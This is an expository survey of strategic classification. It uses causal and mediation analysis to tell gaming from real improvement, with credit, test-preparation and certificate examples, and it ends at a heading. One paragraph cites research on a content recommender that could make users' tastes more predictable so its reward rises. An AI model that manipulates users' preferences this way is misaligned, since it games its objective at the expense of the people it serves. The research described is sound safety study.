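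Xie and colleagues prove that if q + ε is at least 1, raising the threshold always makes manipulation more likely. Improvement is the more promising option in that case, but its advantage falls to zero as the threshold becomes too high for either action to work. If q + ε is below 1, raising the threshold makes manipulation more common up to a certain point and less common beyond it. They also ran the model on American credit scores, with assumed values for q, ε and the costs. When the designer ignored people's responses, 33 per cent of unqualified white applicants and 51 per cent of unqualified African American applicants manipulated. When the designer put extra weight on successful improvement, these shares fell to 14 and 16 per cent.

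This approach counts repaying as improvement and opening cards as manipulation, so it does not need to decide whether utilisation is a cause. However, somebody still has to know that opening a card does not improve a person's ability to repay, just as somebody previously had to know which features were causes. Xie and colleagues build this knowledge into their definitions of the two actions.

Their labels also differ from the definition of gaming in one case. A student who works hard, doesn't become qualified, and still gets a slightly better score has raised the prediction without raising the true outcome. This is gaming under the definition, but Xie and colleagues call it failed improvement, and most people would probably agree with them.

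### Putting the hidden action into the diagram

Another option is to keep the diagram and add the missing variables. In *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) let people add some amount to any variable except the outcome, without cutting the arrows into the variable they change. A feature can then rise because someone changed it directly, because one of its causes rose, or both. In the main model, people change the recorded features directly. An appendix shows how to limit them to changing hidden effort, by making direct changes to recorded features infinitely costly. If no feature causes the outcome and changing any common cause is infinitely costly, the result is the 2015 game, in which all adaptation is gaming.

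In this framework, the variable a person changes depends on how much effort each change takes and how much she gains from it. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a chain like the one from practice to skill to contributions. Suppose one unit of practice adds one unit of skill, and one unit of skill adds α contributions. An applicant can practise or pad her count, but the sum of the squares of the two efforts cannot exceed a fixed limit. If the company rewards contributions, her best response is to practise α units for every unit of padding. Greater skill then accounts for a share α²/(1 + α²) of the rise in contributions, which is 1 per cent when α = 0.1 and 90 per cent when α = 3.

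Yan and colleagues add that rewarding a proxy that is hard to fake, like the freelancers' ratings, can lead people to work on causes of the outcome that the designer can't see.

Somerstep, Sun and Ritov (2024), in *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets*, go to the opposite extreme from the 2015 game. Their agents change the true outcome, and the features follow. The main example is a model of the labour market that the economists Coate and Loury published in 1993. An employer can't see whether a worker is skilled, so it gives everyone an imperfect test and hires those who score above a bar. Workers can pay to become skilled, and the cost differs from one worker to the next. A worker trains if

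wage × (chance that a skilled worker passes − chance that an unskilled worker passes) > her cost of training.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the wage is 10 and that the costs of training are spread evenly between 0 and 10.

| Bar | Skilled workers who pass | Unskilled workers who pass | Expected gain from training | Workers who train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 95% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Middle | 90% | 40% | 5 | 50% |
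| High | 10% | 0% | 1 | 10% |

Although the test score is a proxy, workers in this model cannot game the test, because they can improve their chances only by becoming skilled. Somerstep and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, an employer who anticipates the workers' response earns more and has a more skilled workforce than one who only reacts to it. In simulations of a more complex market, however, workers were worse off overall when employers anticipated their response.

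Real tests lie between these extremes, and *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general model that covers the whole range. In it, a person chooses an action that can change both her features and her outcome. The rule affects which action she picks but not what the action does. Coate and Loury's model is the special case in which the action is becoming skilled. The general model is probably the cleanest way to describe the bank's problem, with repaying and opening cards as two actions that lead to the same utilisation but different chances of repayment. But the designer needs data on the features and outcomes that go with each action, which a bank that records only utilisation does not have.

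### How far a finer diagram helps

A defender of the causal account could say that these problems only show that the original diagrams were too crude. If we replace utilisation with the balance and the limit, and add studying and cheating as causes of the exam score, we can again distinguish gaming from improvement.

This works for the two responses described so far, but the balance can also be ambiguous. A borrower might pay off 2,000 from her wages or by emptying her savings, or she might move 2,000 of debt to a lender the bank doesn't know about. Her card balance is 2,000 in each case. But if she emptied her savings, she has nothing left for an emergency, and if she moved the debt, she owes as much as before. The limit might matter too, since unused credit could get her through a bad month or tempt her to borrow more.

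An analyst can stop splitting a variable once all the remaining ways of changing it have the same effect on the outcome, which is what Spirtes and Scheines mean by a determinate effect. Two analysts who both reach this point and draw the causal arrows correctly will agree on how a borrower's action changed her chance of repaying, even if they use different variables.

So the defence is mostly right, but going far enough may require variables like "paid off 2,000 from her wages", which are really descriptions of actions. Asking whether such a variable causes repayment is the same as asking whether the action helps, so the diagram no longer makes the question easier to answer. People also sometimes disagree about what a coarse variable consists of. Dong's example is race, which some people understand biologically and others socially, so they would split it into different components. "Experience"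 on a programmer's CV could cause a similar but milder dispute.

### What a designer can learn from the coarse feature

Suppose the bank announces its rule and then sees 1,000 borrowers go from 80 to 40 per cent. The bank can conclude only that any one borrower's chance of repaying has risen by between 0 and 15 percentage points, and even that assumes there are no other ways of reaching 40 per cent.

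If the bank lends to all of them and compares them with similar borrowers who never heard of the rule, it can learn the average effect. If 400 paid off debt and 600 opened cards, the average chance of repaying rises by 6 points, from 60 to 66 per cent. That is a sound estimate of the rule's effect on these borrowers, but not of the effect of lowering utilisation. If a card company starts approving applications within a minute, so that only 100 of the next 1,000 borrowers pay off debt, the average rises by 1.5 points for the same fall in utilisation.

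Tsao and colleagues find the same limit on what researchers can learn from instrumental variables. An instrument is an outside influence that moves the variable of interest and affects the outcome only through that variable, and researchers use one when they can't run an experiment. The bank might treat its own announcement as an instrument for utilisation. If the instrument moves the two components by δ₁ and δ₂, the resulting estimate is

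(β₁δ₁ + β₂δ₂) / (α₁δ₁ + α₂δ₂).

This depends on how the instrument moved the components. Unless the components have proportional effects, a later intervention that moves them in different proportions will generally have a different effect. Tsao and colleagues say that matching the proportions would take detailed knowledge of the components or an extraordinary coincidence. They also show that someone who sees only the coarse variable needs assumptions that are usually untestable to rule out that the instrument affects the outcome by another route.

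Other measurements can help show whether a variable is too coarse. In the second cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that researchers also record two other diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. Among people with the same total cholesterol, neither disease helps predict heart disease. Under Spirtes and Scheines's assumptions, researchers can infer from this that total cholesterol has a determinate effect. A bank could similarly check whether the number of recently opened accounts predicts repayment among borrowers with the same utilisation. If it does, utilisation may be too coarse.

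Experimenting with different rules is of limited help. Yan and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on people's costs, a designer can work out the diagram for n features in n rounds by rewarding one feature at a time. But they assume that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of two variables in the diagram. If a bank records only utilisation and repayment, debt is an unrecorded common cause of both.

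The bank could also change its rule so that the ambiguity matters less. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires modellers to state how people carry out a change in a coarse variable. For example, if doctors only prescribe diets with similar effects on HDL and LDL, a model that uses total cholesterol instead of the two kinds has less error. A bank can impose a similar restriction by dividing each borrower's current balance by her limit before the announcement. Opening cards then leaves her at 80 per cent, while repaying 2,000 still brings her down to 40. The bank would no longer need to find out which she had done, although she could still move her debt to another lender.

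## Splitting one action into an improving part and a gaming part

The borrower with high utilisation could repay debt or open cards, and a sufficiently detailed diagram can separate those two responses. Test preparation is harder to classify because a student may learn some of the subject and some test-taking tricks in the same hour.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of preparation raises a student's knowledge by 2 points and her test technique by 3. Technique covers things like pacing and ruling out wrong answers, which help on this test and nowhere else. Leaving out the noise, let

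- score := knowledge + technique
- prediction := 0.4 × score
- true outcome := 0.5 × knowledge

The hour then raises her score by 5, the prediction by 2.0 and the true outcome by 1.0.

Miller and colleagues would count the hour as improvement because the outcome rises. They would have to say the same of an hour that added 3 points of technique and a hundredth of a point of knowledge. Other models also make people choose between gaming and improvement. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), manipulation and genuine improvement are separate options. *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) gives each agent, such as a health insurance plan, a single number for how averse it is to gaming.

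### Effects along chosen paths

Mediation analysis, the branch of causal inference that studies how a cause produces its effect, offers a way to split an action's effect into an improving part and a gaming part. Nobody seems to have applied its path-by-path methods to gaming in strategic classification yet, so the decomposition below combines existing ideas.

The main definitions come from *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), which first appeared in 2001. Let x stand for preparing and x* for not preparing. Let V be the variable we want to explain, here the prediction, and let Z be a variable on the causal path from preparing to V.

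- The total effect, E(V_x) − E(V_x*), is the difference that preparing makes by all routes together.
- The natural direct effect, E(V_{x, Z_x*}) − E(V_x*), is the difference it makes if Z keeps the value it would have had without preparation.
- The indirect effect, E(V_{x*, Z_x}) − E(V_x*), is the difference it makes if the student doesn't prepare but Z takes the value it would have had if she had.

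If Z is knowledge, the total effect of the hour is 2.0, the indirect effect is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the direct effect is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. The direct effect runs through technique, and is called "direct" only because it bypasses knowledge.

A path-specific effect extends the idea to any set of paths. We choose which arrows transmit the action's effect, and every other arrow carries the value its starting variable would have had without the action. The path-specific effect is the total effect in this altered model. For the path preparation → knowledge → score → prediction, we hold technique at its old level and again get 0.8.

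Pearl gives a practical reason for wanting such numbers. A drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may change how well the drug works. A manufacturer who plans to remove the side effect needs to know how well the drug would work without the headaches and the aspirin. A test maker who rewrites the questions so that technique no longer helps would likewise learn that an hour of preparation still raises the prediction by 0.8.

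The closest existing application seems to be in training AI systems. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worry that a content recommender may make its users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to them. They train the system only on the part of an action's effect on its reward that doesn't pass through users' preferences. In their simulation, this slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The equivalent in admissions would be to reward a student only for the part of her score that came through knowledge. But a university that sees a score rise by 5 points can't tell which of those points came from knowledge.

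### Two measures of how much was real

The prediction rises by 2.0, and knowledge accounts for 0.8 of that, or 40 per cent. The outcome rises by 1.0, which is 50 per cent of the rise in the prediction. Both percentages seem to measure how much of the student's gain was real. They differ because the classifier adds 0.4 to the prediction for each point of knowledge, while each point raises the outcome by 0.5.

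The classifier's weight of 0.4 may be justified, even though a point of knowledge raises the outcome by 0.5. The same weight applies to a point of technique, which adds nothing to the outcome, so it has to be a compromise between 0.5 and zero. Suppose that before anyone prepared, knowledge and technique varied independently, and the variance of knowledge was four times that of technique. Two students whose scores differed by 5 points would then differ by 4 points of knowledge on average, and so by 2.0 in the outcome, which is exactly what a weight of 0.4 predicts. But knowledge makes up only 40 per cent of what an hour of preparation adds to the score, compared with 80 per cent of the ordinary difference between students, so preparation raises the outcome by half as much as the classifier predicts.

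The two measures can come apart much further.

| Change | Rise in prediction | Rise in outcome | Share through knowledge | Outcome gain as share of predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of preparation | 2.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 50% |
| The same hour, with a weight of 0.2 on the score | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 100% |
| 5 points of knowledge alone | 2.0 | 2.5 | 100% | 125% |
| 5 points of technique alone | 2.0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

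In the second row the prediction rises by exactly as much as the outcome, although most of the rise comes from technique. A university that wants to know how far to discount the scores of prepared applicants therefore needs the last column. The share through knowledge is more useful to a test maker deciding whether to change the questions, or to someone judging what a preparation course teaches. It also doesn't depend on the units of the prediction, whereas the measure in the last column makes sense only if prediction and outcome are on the same scale, so a lender couldn't use it to compare credit scores with repayments.

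### The improving path can bypass the outcome

Defining the improving part as the effect that reaches the prediction through the true outcome would make it zero in the test example. Knowledge has one arrow into the score and another into the outcome, but no arrow leads from the outcome to the score. If the outcome is how well the student does at university, it happens after the test and couldn't have affected the score.

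Yan and colleagues have a similar diagram for admission to PhD programmes, where the outcome is research ability. Mathematics courses improve both research ability and the reasoning that applicants need for the GRE, a standardised test. The path from the courses to the GRE score doesn't pass through research ability. Practising GRE questions may raise only the score. Recommendation letters depend on research ability, so when an applicant gets better letters by becoming a better researcher, the path passes through the outcome.

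A better rule counts a path as improving if, somewhere after the action, it passes through the outcome or a cause of the outcome. The action itself has to be excluded because the hour of preparation is a cause of the outcome, so including it would make every path qualify. The rule does not measure how much the outcome improves. A mathematics course could raise an applicant's GRE score a lot and her research ability very little, and the whole rise in the score would still be attributed to an improving path.

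### How effort spreads through a diagram

When all the effects are linear, matrices can do the adding up. Efthymiou and colleagues put the weights of the arrows into an adjacency matrix A. Its entry in row i and column j is the amount by which one more unit of variable i raises variable j through the arrow between them, or zero if there is no arrow. Multiplying A by itself gives the effects that travel along two arrows, A³ gives those that travel along three, and so on. The contribution matrix is the sum of these powers,

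C = I + A + A² + …,

where I, the identity matrix, stands for the effect of each variable on itself. The sum comes to an end because a diagram without loops has a longest path. If e lists the effort that a person puts directly into each variable, the variables change by Cᵀe, where the raised T means that rows and columns swap places.

Efthymiou and colleagues illustrate this with three variables. The first affects the other two, and the second also affects the third. Suppose these are knowledge, technique and score, and each point of knowledge makes technique easier to pick up and adds half a point of it.

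| Effect | One arrow (A) | Two arrows (A²) | Contribution matrix (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge on technique | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge on score | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Technique on score | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each variable on itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Now let the hour of preparation put 2 points of direct effort into knowledge and 2 into technique. Knowledge rises by 2, technique by 0.5 × 2 + 2 = 3, and the score by 1.5 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 5. These are the same totals as before, but three paths now lead to the prediction:

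- preparation → knowledge → score: 2 points, worth 0.8
- preparation → knowledge → technique → score: 1 point, worth 0.4
- preparation → technique → score: 2 points, worth 0.8

The middle path passes through a cause of the outcome, so it counts as improving, and the improving share is 60 per cent instead of 40. Someone who sees only how much knowledge, technique and the score have risen can't tell which figure is right, because that depends on whether knowledge improves technique. One could object to counting the middle path as improving, since the extra half-points of technique are no more useful at university than any others. If only the direct arrow from knowledge to the score counts, the share is 40 per cent again.

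The matrix also shows how a student would divide her effort if she could choose freely. A unit of direct effort raises the prediction by 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 if spent on knowledge and by 0.4 if spent on technique. Efthymiou and colleagues prove that when the cost per unit of effort is constant within each feature, it is optimal to put all effort into the feature with the largest gain per unit of cost. The student would therefore work only on knowledge, unless effort there costs more than 1.5 times as much as effort on technique.

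*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) adds a second set of coefficients for the effect of direct effort on the true outcome. In the example, these are 0.5 for knowledge and zero for technique and the score, so the hour raises the outcome by 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. This is still half the predicted gain, however we count the middle path.

### Parts that don't add up

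On a real test, knowledge and technique probably interact. Better pacing gets a student to more questions, but she gains from this only if she can answer them. Suppose that, with both measured from her level before she prepared,

score := knowledge + technique + 0.5 × knowledge × technique.

The same hour now raises the score by 2 + 3 + 3 = 8. The last 3 points appear only when knowledge and technique both rise, so we credit them to whichever we raise second.

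| Order | Through knowledge | Through technique |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge rises first | 2 points (25%) | 6 points (75%) |
| Technique rises first | 5 points (62.5%) | 3 points (37.5%) |

Pearl proves more generally that the total effect of an action equals its indirect effect *minus* the direct effect of undoing it. Here the indirect effect is 2, and the direct effect of taking away the student's technique while she keeps her new knowledge is −6, so the total is 2 − (−6) = 8. In a linear model, undoing a change has the opposite effect of making it, so the total is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

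Researchers usually deal with this by choosing an order. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) describes the standard decomposition, which measures the direct part with the intermediate variable at its untreated level and the indirect part with the treatment already in place. The parts always add up to the total, but they would in the opposite order too. We could average the two orders and say that knowledge accounts for 44 per cent of the rise. This would be a reasonable way to divide a joint gain, but it wouldn't correspond to anything that happened to the student.

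Percentages are also misleading when paths work in opposite directions. Ling, Sen and Ziani (2026), in *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions*, model students who may take a test twice. Some universities combine the best result from each section, a practice called superscoring, while others take the best complete sitting. Suppose the test has two equally weighted sections, and luck on each follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A student who retakes the test without further study can expect to gain 0.56σ under superscoring and 0.40σ under the other rule. None of that gain comes from greater knowledge. But Ling and colleagues find that students prepare less for the first test when they know they can retake it, so superscoring can raise the scores they submit while reducing how much they learn. If luck added 10 points and lost study took away 4, the score would rise by 6 points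 and luck would account for 167 per cent of the rise, so it is clearer to report the points for each path.

### The recanting witness

An analyst can at least choose the order and state it. A harder problem arises when one variable lies on both a path we want to count and a path we want to leave out.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, use the AIDS drug AZT as an example. In their diagram, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. Suppose we want the effect of AZT on survival with the route through antibiotics switched off. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so the calculation needs the patient's pneumonia to be as it would be with AZT on the direct route, and as it would be without AZT on the route through antibiotics. They call such a variable a recanting witness,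 after a witness who changes his story. Headaches don't cause this problem because, in the diagram, they affect survival only through painkillers.

They prove that an effect with a recanting witness can't be worked out from data, even with every possible experiment on the variables in the diagram. The proof uses two models that give the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. In a rough version for the test, there are three equally common types of student, and each either masters a topic or doesn't.

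| Type of student | World 1: without → with preparation | World 2: without → with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| First | Masters it → doesn't | Masters it → masters it |
| Second | Doesn't → masters it | Doesn't → masters it |
| Third | Doesn't → masters it | Doesn't → doesn't |

In both worlds, a third of students master the topic without preparation and two-thirds master it with preparation. Students learn the relevant technique if and only if they master the topic. Anyone who has mastered the topic or learned the technique passes, and anyone who has done neither passes half the time. Preparation therefore raises the pass rate from 4/6 to 5/6 in both worlds.

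To measure how much of this effect runs directly from knowledge to passing, rather than through technique, we give each student the knowledge she would have with preparation and the technique she would have without it. In World 1, everyone then has knowledge or technique and passes, so the effect is 2/6. In World 2, the third type has neither, so the pass rate is 5/6 and the effect is 1/6. We can't determine by experiment which world we are in, because each student either prepares or doesn't. If we could assume that preparation never makes anyone lose a topic, only World 2 would remain, but that assumption would have to come from outside the data.

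If every path through knowledge counts as improving, including the one that continues to technique, knowledge no longer has to respond to the action along one path and ignore it along another. It is then not a recanting witness. Avin and colleagues prove that, when the noise terms are independent, experiments can identify any path-specific effect that has no recanting witness, and that all such effects can be defined by cutting only arrows that leave the action itself. The 60 per cent in the three-variable example is therefore a safer figure to aim for than the 40 per cent.

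That doesn't help if the arrow runs the other way. Suppose that students with better technique get through more practice questions and so learn more. Technique then affects the score both directly, which we want to leave out, and through knowledge, which we want to count, so technique becomes the recanting witness. Confidence could also be one. An hour of preparation may calm a student's nerves, which helps her both to learn and to perform during the test. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) states that, for the simple split into direct and indirect effects, the treatment must not cause anything that affects both the intermediate variable and the final one.

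Avin and colleagues point out that the problem does not arise in linear models, because each arrow has a fixed weight that applies to everyone. This is why the contribution matrix could separate all three paths. In reality, the weights may differ between students.

### Hidden variables and ways around them

A university is unlikely to have a record of confidence, and it usually has no separate measure of technique. Wu and colleagues note that researchers often don't know which variables are recanting witnesses, let alone measure them. They show how to use two stand-ins for a hidden witness to recover the effect that runs directly from a treatment to an intermediate variable and then to the outcome, bypassing the witness. For confidence, the stand-ins might be a questionnaire and a teacher's impression. Given confidence and preparation, the questionnaire must give no further information about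 knowledge or the score. The teacher's impression must depend on preparation only through confidence. The stand-ins must also be detailed enough to capture how confidence varies. Most of these conditions can't be checked directly because nobody observes confidence.

Another approach replaces the quantity that can't be estimated with a similar one that can. It takes the knowledge this student would have had without preparation and substitutes a value drawn at random from the knowledge that students with her background would have had. Statisticians call the random value a recanting twin. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this substitute in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*. The substitute matches the original exactly if the outcome model is linear and has no interaction between the intermediate variables. In simulations with 320 settings where effects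 were non-linear and differed in direction between people, the two quantities gave different answers about which path mattered more in 15 to 56 per cent of cases, and about whether a path helped or harmed in 5 to 43 per cent. The results depended heavily on how a person's value with the treatment is related to her value without it, which is what differs between the two worlds in the table. A university that used the twin to decide whether knowledge or technique contributed more could easily get the wrong answer.

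Splitting the action before anyone takes it may be more practical. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reinterprets path-specific effects as the effects of interventions on an expanded diagram, in which the treatment has separate components with their own arrows. A tutoring company could separate the components by offering one course that teaches only the subject and another that teaches only technique. It would randomly assign students to either course, both or neither.

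In the three-variable example, the subject course would raise the prediction by 1.2, the technique course by 0.8, and both together by 2.0. The company would find the 60 per cent from test scores alone, without measuring knowledge or technique. If the courses interacted, the gain from taking both would differ from the sum of the separate gains, and the company would see the difference. It would still not learn how much of the subject course's 1.2 came through technique. The experiment also works only if the subject course teaches no exam tricks. A teacher who goes through old exam papers in class, for example, is teaching both subject and technique.

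## When the same action helps some people and not others

An hour of test preparation can involve both learning and gaming for the same student. An action can also improve some of the people who take it and leave others unchanged.

Suppose the software company gives credit for a training certificate, and a hundred applicants take the course to get one. The certificate raises the prediction for all of them. The course turns 60 of them into skilled programmers but doesn't change the programming ability of the other 40, of whom 20 could already program well and 20 still can't.

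| | Already skilled | Become skilled | Stay unskilled | Average effect on skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 beginners | 0 | 45 | 5 | 0.9 |
| 50 applicants with some experience | 20 | 15 | 15 | 0.3 |
| All 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0.6 |

The diagram for this course needs an arrow from training to skill because training changes some people's skill, though not necessarily everyone's. If improving means changing a cause of the outcome, all hundred applicants improved, but 40 of them also gamed if gaming means raising the prediction without raising the true outcome.

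### Effect and intention

The 20 who were already skilled misled nobody, because the company now correctly predicts that they can program. They count as gaming only because the definition compares their skill with what it would have been without the course. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) divides people in the same way, into those who are already qualified, those who can become qualified and those who can't. The designer in that model wants to accept as many qualified people and as few unqualified people as possible. By her standard, the certificate leads to 80 right decisions and 20 wrong ones, regardless of when the 80 became qualified.

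The 20 who stayed unskilled might include someone who did every exercise and someone who paid a friend to do them. The course had the same effect on both, so a definition based on effects can't distinguish them. Some of the 60 may also have enrolled only for the certificate and learned to program anyway.

Considering intentions doesn't help much within the formal model, where everyone wants only a better prediction. If wanting that made someone a gamer, all hundred people would be gamers. What a person could have known seems more relevant. If nobody could tell in advance who would benefit, each beginner took the same gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success, and it would be odd to call the five who lost it gamers. An experienced programmer who knew she would learn nothing is in a different position, though she may have had no other way to show her ability.

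I(f), the average change in the outcome that a classifier induces, is a reasonable measure of a rule but a poor basis for accusing a person of gaming. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that calling an adaptation "gaming" often expresses a moral judgement, but their formulas don't measure blame.

### A cause with no average effect

In the certificate example the average at least points in the right direction for most people. Miller and colleagues also give an example in which it is uninformative about everyone. Let

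Y = εX,

where ε is independent of X and averages zero. To make this concrete, let X be the intensity of a training programme and Y a person's skill relative to some standard. Suppose the programme suits half of all applicants (ε = 1) and confuses the other half (ε = −1).

| | Skill at X = 1 | Skill at X = 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with ε = 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Applicants with ε = −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |

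Training affects every applicant's skill, but average skill is zero at any intensity, so I(f) is zero whatever rule the company publishes. By the formal definition, every rule therefore incentivizes gaming. Looking separately at people who start with different amounts of training doesn't change this, because X carries no information about ε.

The example also shows a limit of the proof that finding a classifier that induces improvement reveals which way causal arrows point. The proof assumes that, for every arrow, some way of setting the cause raises the average of the effect. In the example, no way of setting training raises average skill, so the search for a good classifier fails, just as it would if skill caused training. Miller and colleagues show that the assumption holds, under some technical conditions, in models with additive noise, where Y := g(X) + U. But in such a model, everyone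 who moves from x to x′ gains the same amount, g(x′) − g(x), so an action can't help one person and fail another.

An experiment could still detect the harm if the company looked at more than the averages. At X = 3, half of the applicants have a skill of −3, which is lower than anyone's skill at X = 1, so that half must have got worse. If the company knew the equation, it could work out ε for anyone whose training and skill it had measured. Someone with X = 1 and Y = −1 has ε = −1 and should avoid the programme.

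### From the population to one person

In the certificate table, 0.6 is the effect for the population, I(f), and 0.9 and 0.3 are the effects for people with particular features, I(f; x). The effect on one person is either 1 or 0, since the course either makes her skilled or doesn't. Knowing that an applicant is a beginner raises our estimate of her gain from 0.6 to 0.9, but five of the 50 beginners learned nothing, and their records look like those of the other 45.

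The effect on one person depends on a counterfactual, so nobody can observe it directly. Testing her before and after is enough only if we can assume that her skill would otherwise have stayed the same, and she might have learned it at work between the tests.

A large randomised trial doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the company runs one and finds that 20 per cent of people are skilled without the course and 80 per cent with it. Those figures fit the table above, but they would also fit if the course made the skilled fifth unskilled and everyone else skilled.

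| Out of 100 people | Nobody gets worse | Some get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled either way | 20 | 0 |
| Become skilled | 60 | 80 |
| Unskilled either way | 20 | 0 |
| Lose their skill | 0 | 20 |

Kallus makes the same point in *What's the Harm?* (2022) about companies that test two versions of a website. If half of the users shown each version click on it, the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of users start clicking and the other half stop. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly and mistakenly expect a randomised trial to reveal the share who benefit.

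### Bounds on individual effects

A trial does limit what that share can be. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, which first appeared in 2000, work out the limits for three quantities. For the certificate, they are:

- the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), that a person would be skilled with the course and unskilled without it
- the probability of necessity (PN), that a person who took the course and is skilled would have been unskilled without it
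- the probability of sufficiency (PS), that a person who didn't take the course and is unskilled would have been skilled with it

If p₁ is the share of people who are skilled with the course and p₀ the share who are skilled without it, then

max(0, p₁ − p₀) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀).

With p₁ = 0.8 and p₀ = 0.2, the course makes between 60 and 80 per cent of people skilled. The two columns of the last table show the two ends of this range. No amount of more data of the same kind would narrow it.

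When people take the course at random, dividing the range for PNS by p₁ puts PN between 0.75 and 1. There is therefore at most a one in four chance that a skilled certificate holder would have been skilled without the course. The course certainly didn't make an unskilled holder skilled. If the course never makes anyone worse, PNS is exactly 0.6 and PN is exactly 0.75. That assumption is plausible for most courses, but less so for one that takes up time people used to spend practising.

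Courts face a similar problem when they decide whether a drug harmed a particular plaintiff. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often held a defendant responsible if exposure more than doubles the risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk implies that PN, the probability that the plaintiff would have been unharmed without the drug, is at least one half, so this rule is a cautious version of "more probable than not".

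Data on people who choose for themselves can add a lot to what a trial shows. In an invented case from Tian and Pearl, a trial finds that 1.6 per cent of patients die with a drug and 1.4 per cent without it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 decline it and 28 die. From the trial, we would expect 28 of these 2,000 patients to die if nobody took the drug. The patients who declined it already account for all 28, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it. The drug therefore killed both of the users who died, which makes PN 100 per cent for these users. The trial alone would have put no limits on their PN, because people who choose a drug may differ from people who get it at random. Applying the trial's death rates to them would have wrongly given a PN of 12.5 per cent.

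Recorded features narrow the limits too. In the certificate example, no beginner is skilled without the course and 90 per cent are skilled with it, so the course must have made exactly 45 of the 50 beginners skilled. Among the experienced applicants, the share rises from 40 to 70 per cent, so the course made between 15 and 30 of them skilled. The total is between 60 and 75, compared with 60 to 80 when we ignored experience. Kallus proves that we can determine from data the exact share of people a change harms only if, in each group of people with the same features, the outcome is certain either with the change or without it. Here, only the beginners meet this condition. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that partial knowledge of the causal diagram can also help by ruling out some of the worlds that would otherwise fit the data.

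Kallus applied such limits to a French trial of support for unemployed people, some of whom received standard benefits and others public or private job counselling. The outcome was whether a person found work within six months. Replacing private with public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, and the averages alone were compatible with no harm to anyone. Once Kallus took people's characteristics into account, the lower limit on the share harmed rose above zero. The change must therefore have kept some people from finding work in that time, although we can't identify them from the data.

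### Models in which people respond differently

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh let both qualified and unqualified people manipulate, improve or do nothing. Improvement always makes a person qualified in their model, but how much manipulation or improvement raises a person's score depends partly on chance. They assume, without testing it, that improvement raises scores more for people who are already qualified, as when a well-prepared student gets more out of revising for an exam.

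In their simulations with American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, improvement adds an average of 0.65 to an unqualified person's score and 0.77 to a qualified person's. Manipulation adds 0.26 for both. Acceptance is worth 1 to a borrower, minus 0.3 if she improves or 0.2 if she manipulates. An unqualified borrower who is 0.1 short of the cutoff has a better than 90 per cent chance of reaching it by manipulating. Improvement would certainly get her there, but the extra certainty isn't worth another 0.1, so she manipulates. For a borrower who is 0.3 short, manipulation works only about 40 per cent of the time, so she improves. Two unqualified people with the same options and the same character can therefore act differently, one manipulating and the other improving, because one started closer to the cutoff.

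The qualified borrowers are harder to classify. Their true outcome is already as high as the model allows, so even what Alhanouti and Naghizadeh call improvement raises only their score. Their manipulation also benefits the lender, which earns money by accepting them. Under certain assumptions about scores and costs, a lender that anticipates people's responses sets a higher bar than one that doesn't. If the cost of improving is low enough, the higher bar leads more people to improve, whether or not they are qualified, while manipulation falls among the unqualified and rises among the qualified. In simulations that relaxed some of those assumptions, the qualified members of mostly unqualified groups improved less and manipulated less. When a lender ignored people's responses and lowered the bar for a disadvantaged group to equalise acceptance rates, that group had less incentive to improve.

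In the model of Shrivastava and colleagues, a person who changes her features may or may not become qualified. Let η(x) be the share of people with features x who are qualified before anyone adapts. An unqualified person who moves from x to x′ becomes qualified with probability

(η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)).

If η rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Out of a hundred people who move, 20 were already qualified, 60 become qualified and 20 remain unqualified, as with the certificate. This is Tian and Pearl's formula for the probability of sufficiency when there is no confounding and nobody gets worse, so using it for a real classifier means accepting both assumptions.

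Shrivastava and colleagues tried the model on several datasets, including one on home-equity credit. With a standard classifier, 141 people in the test data changed their features and 35 of them became qualified. With a classifier trained to take improvement into account, 92 people changed their features and 47 became qualified. These improvements were simulated by drawing them at random using the formula, so the counts show what would happen if the assumptions held, not whether real borrowers would become more likely to repay.

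### Ranking organisations by their willingness to game

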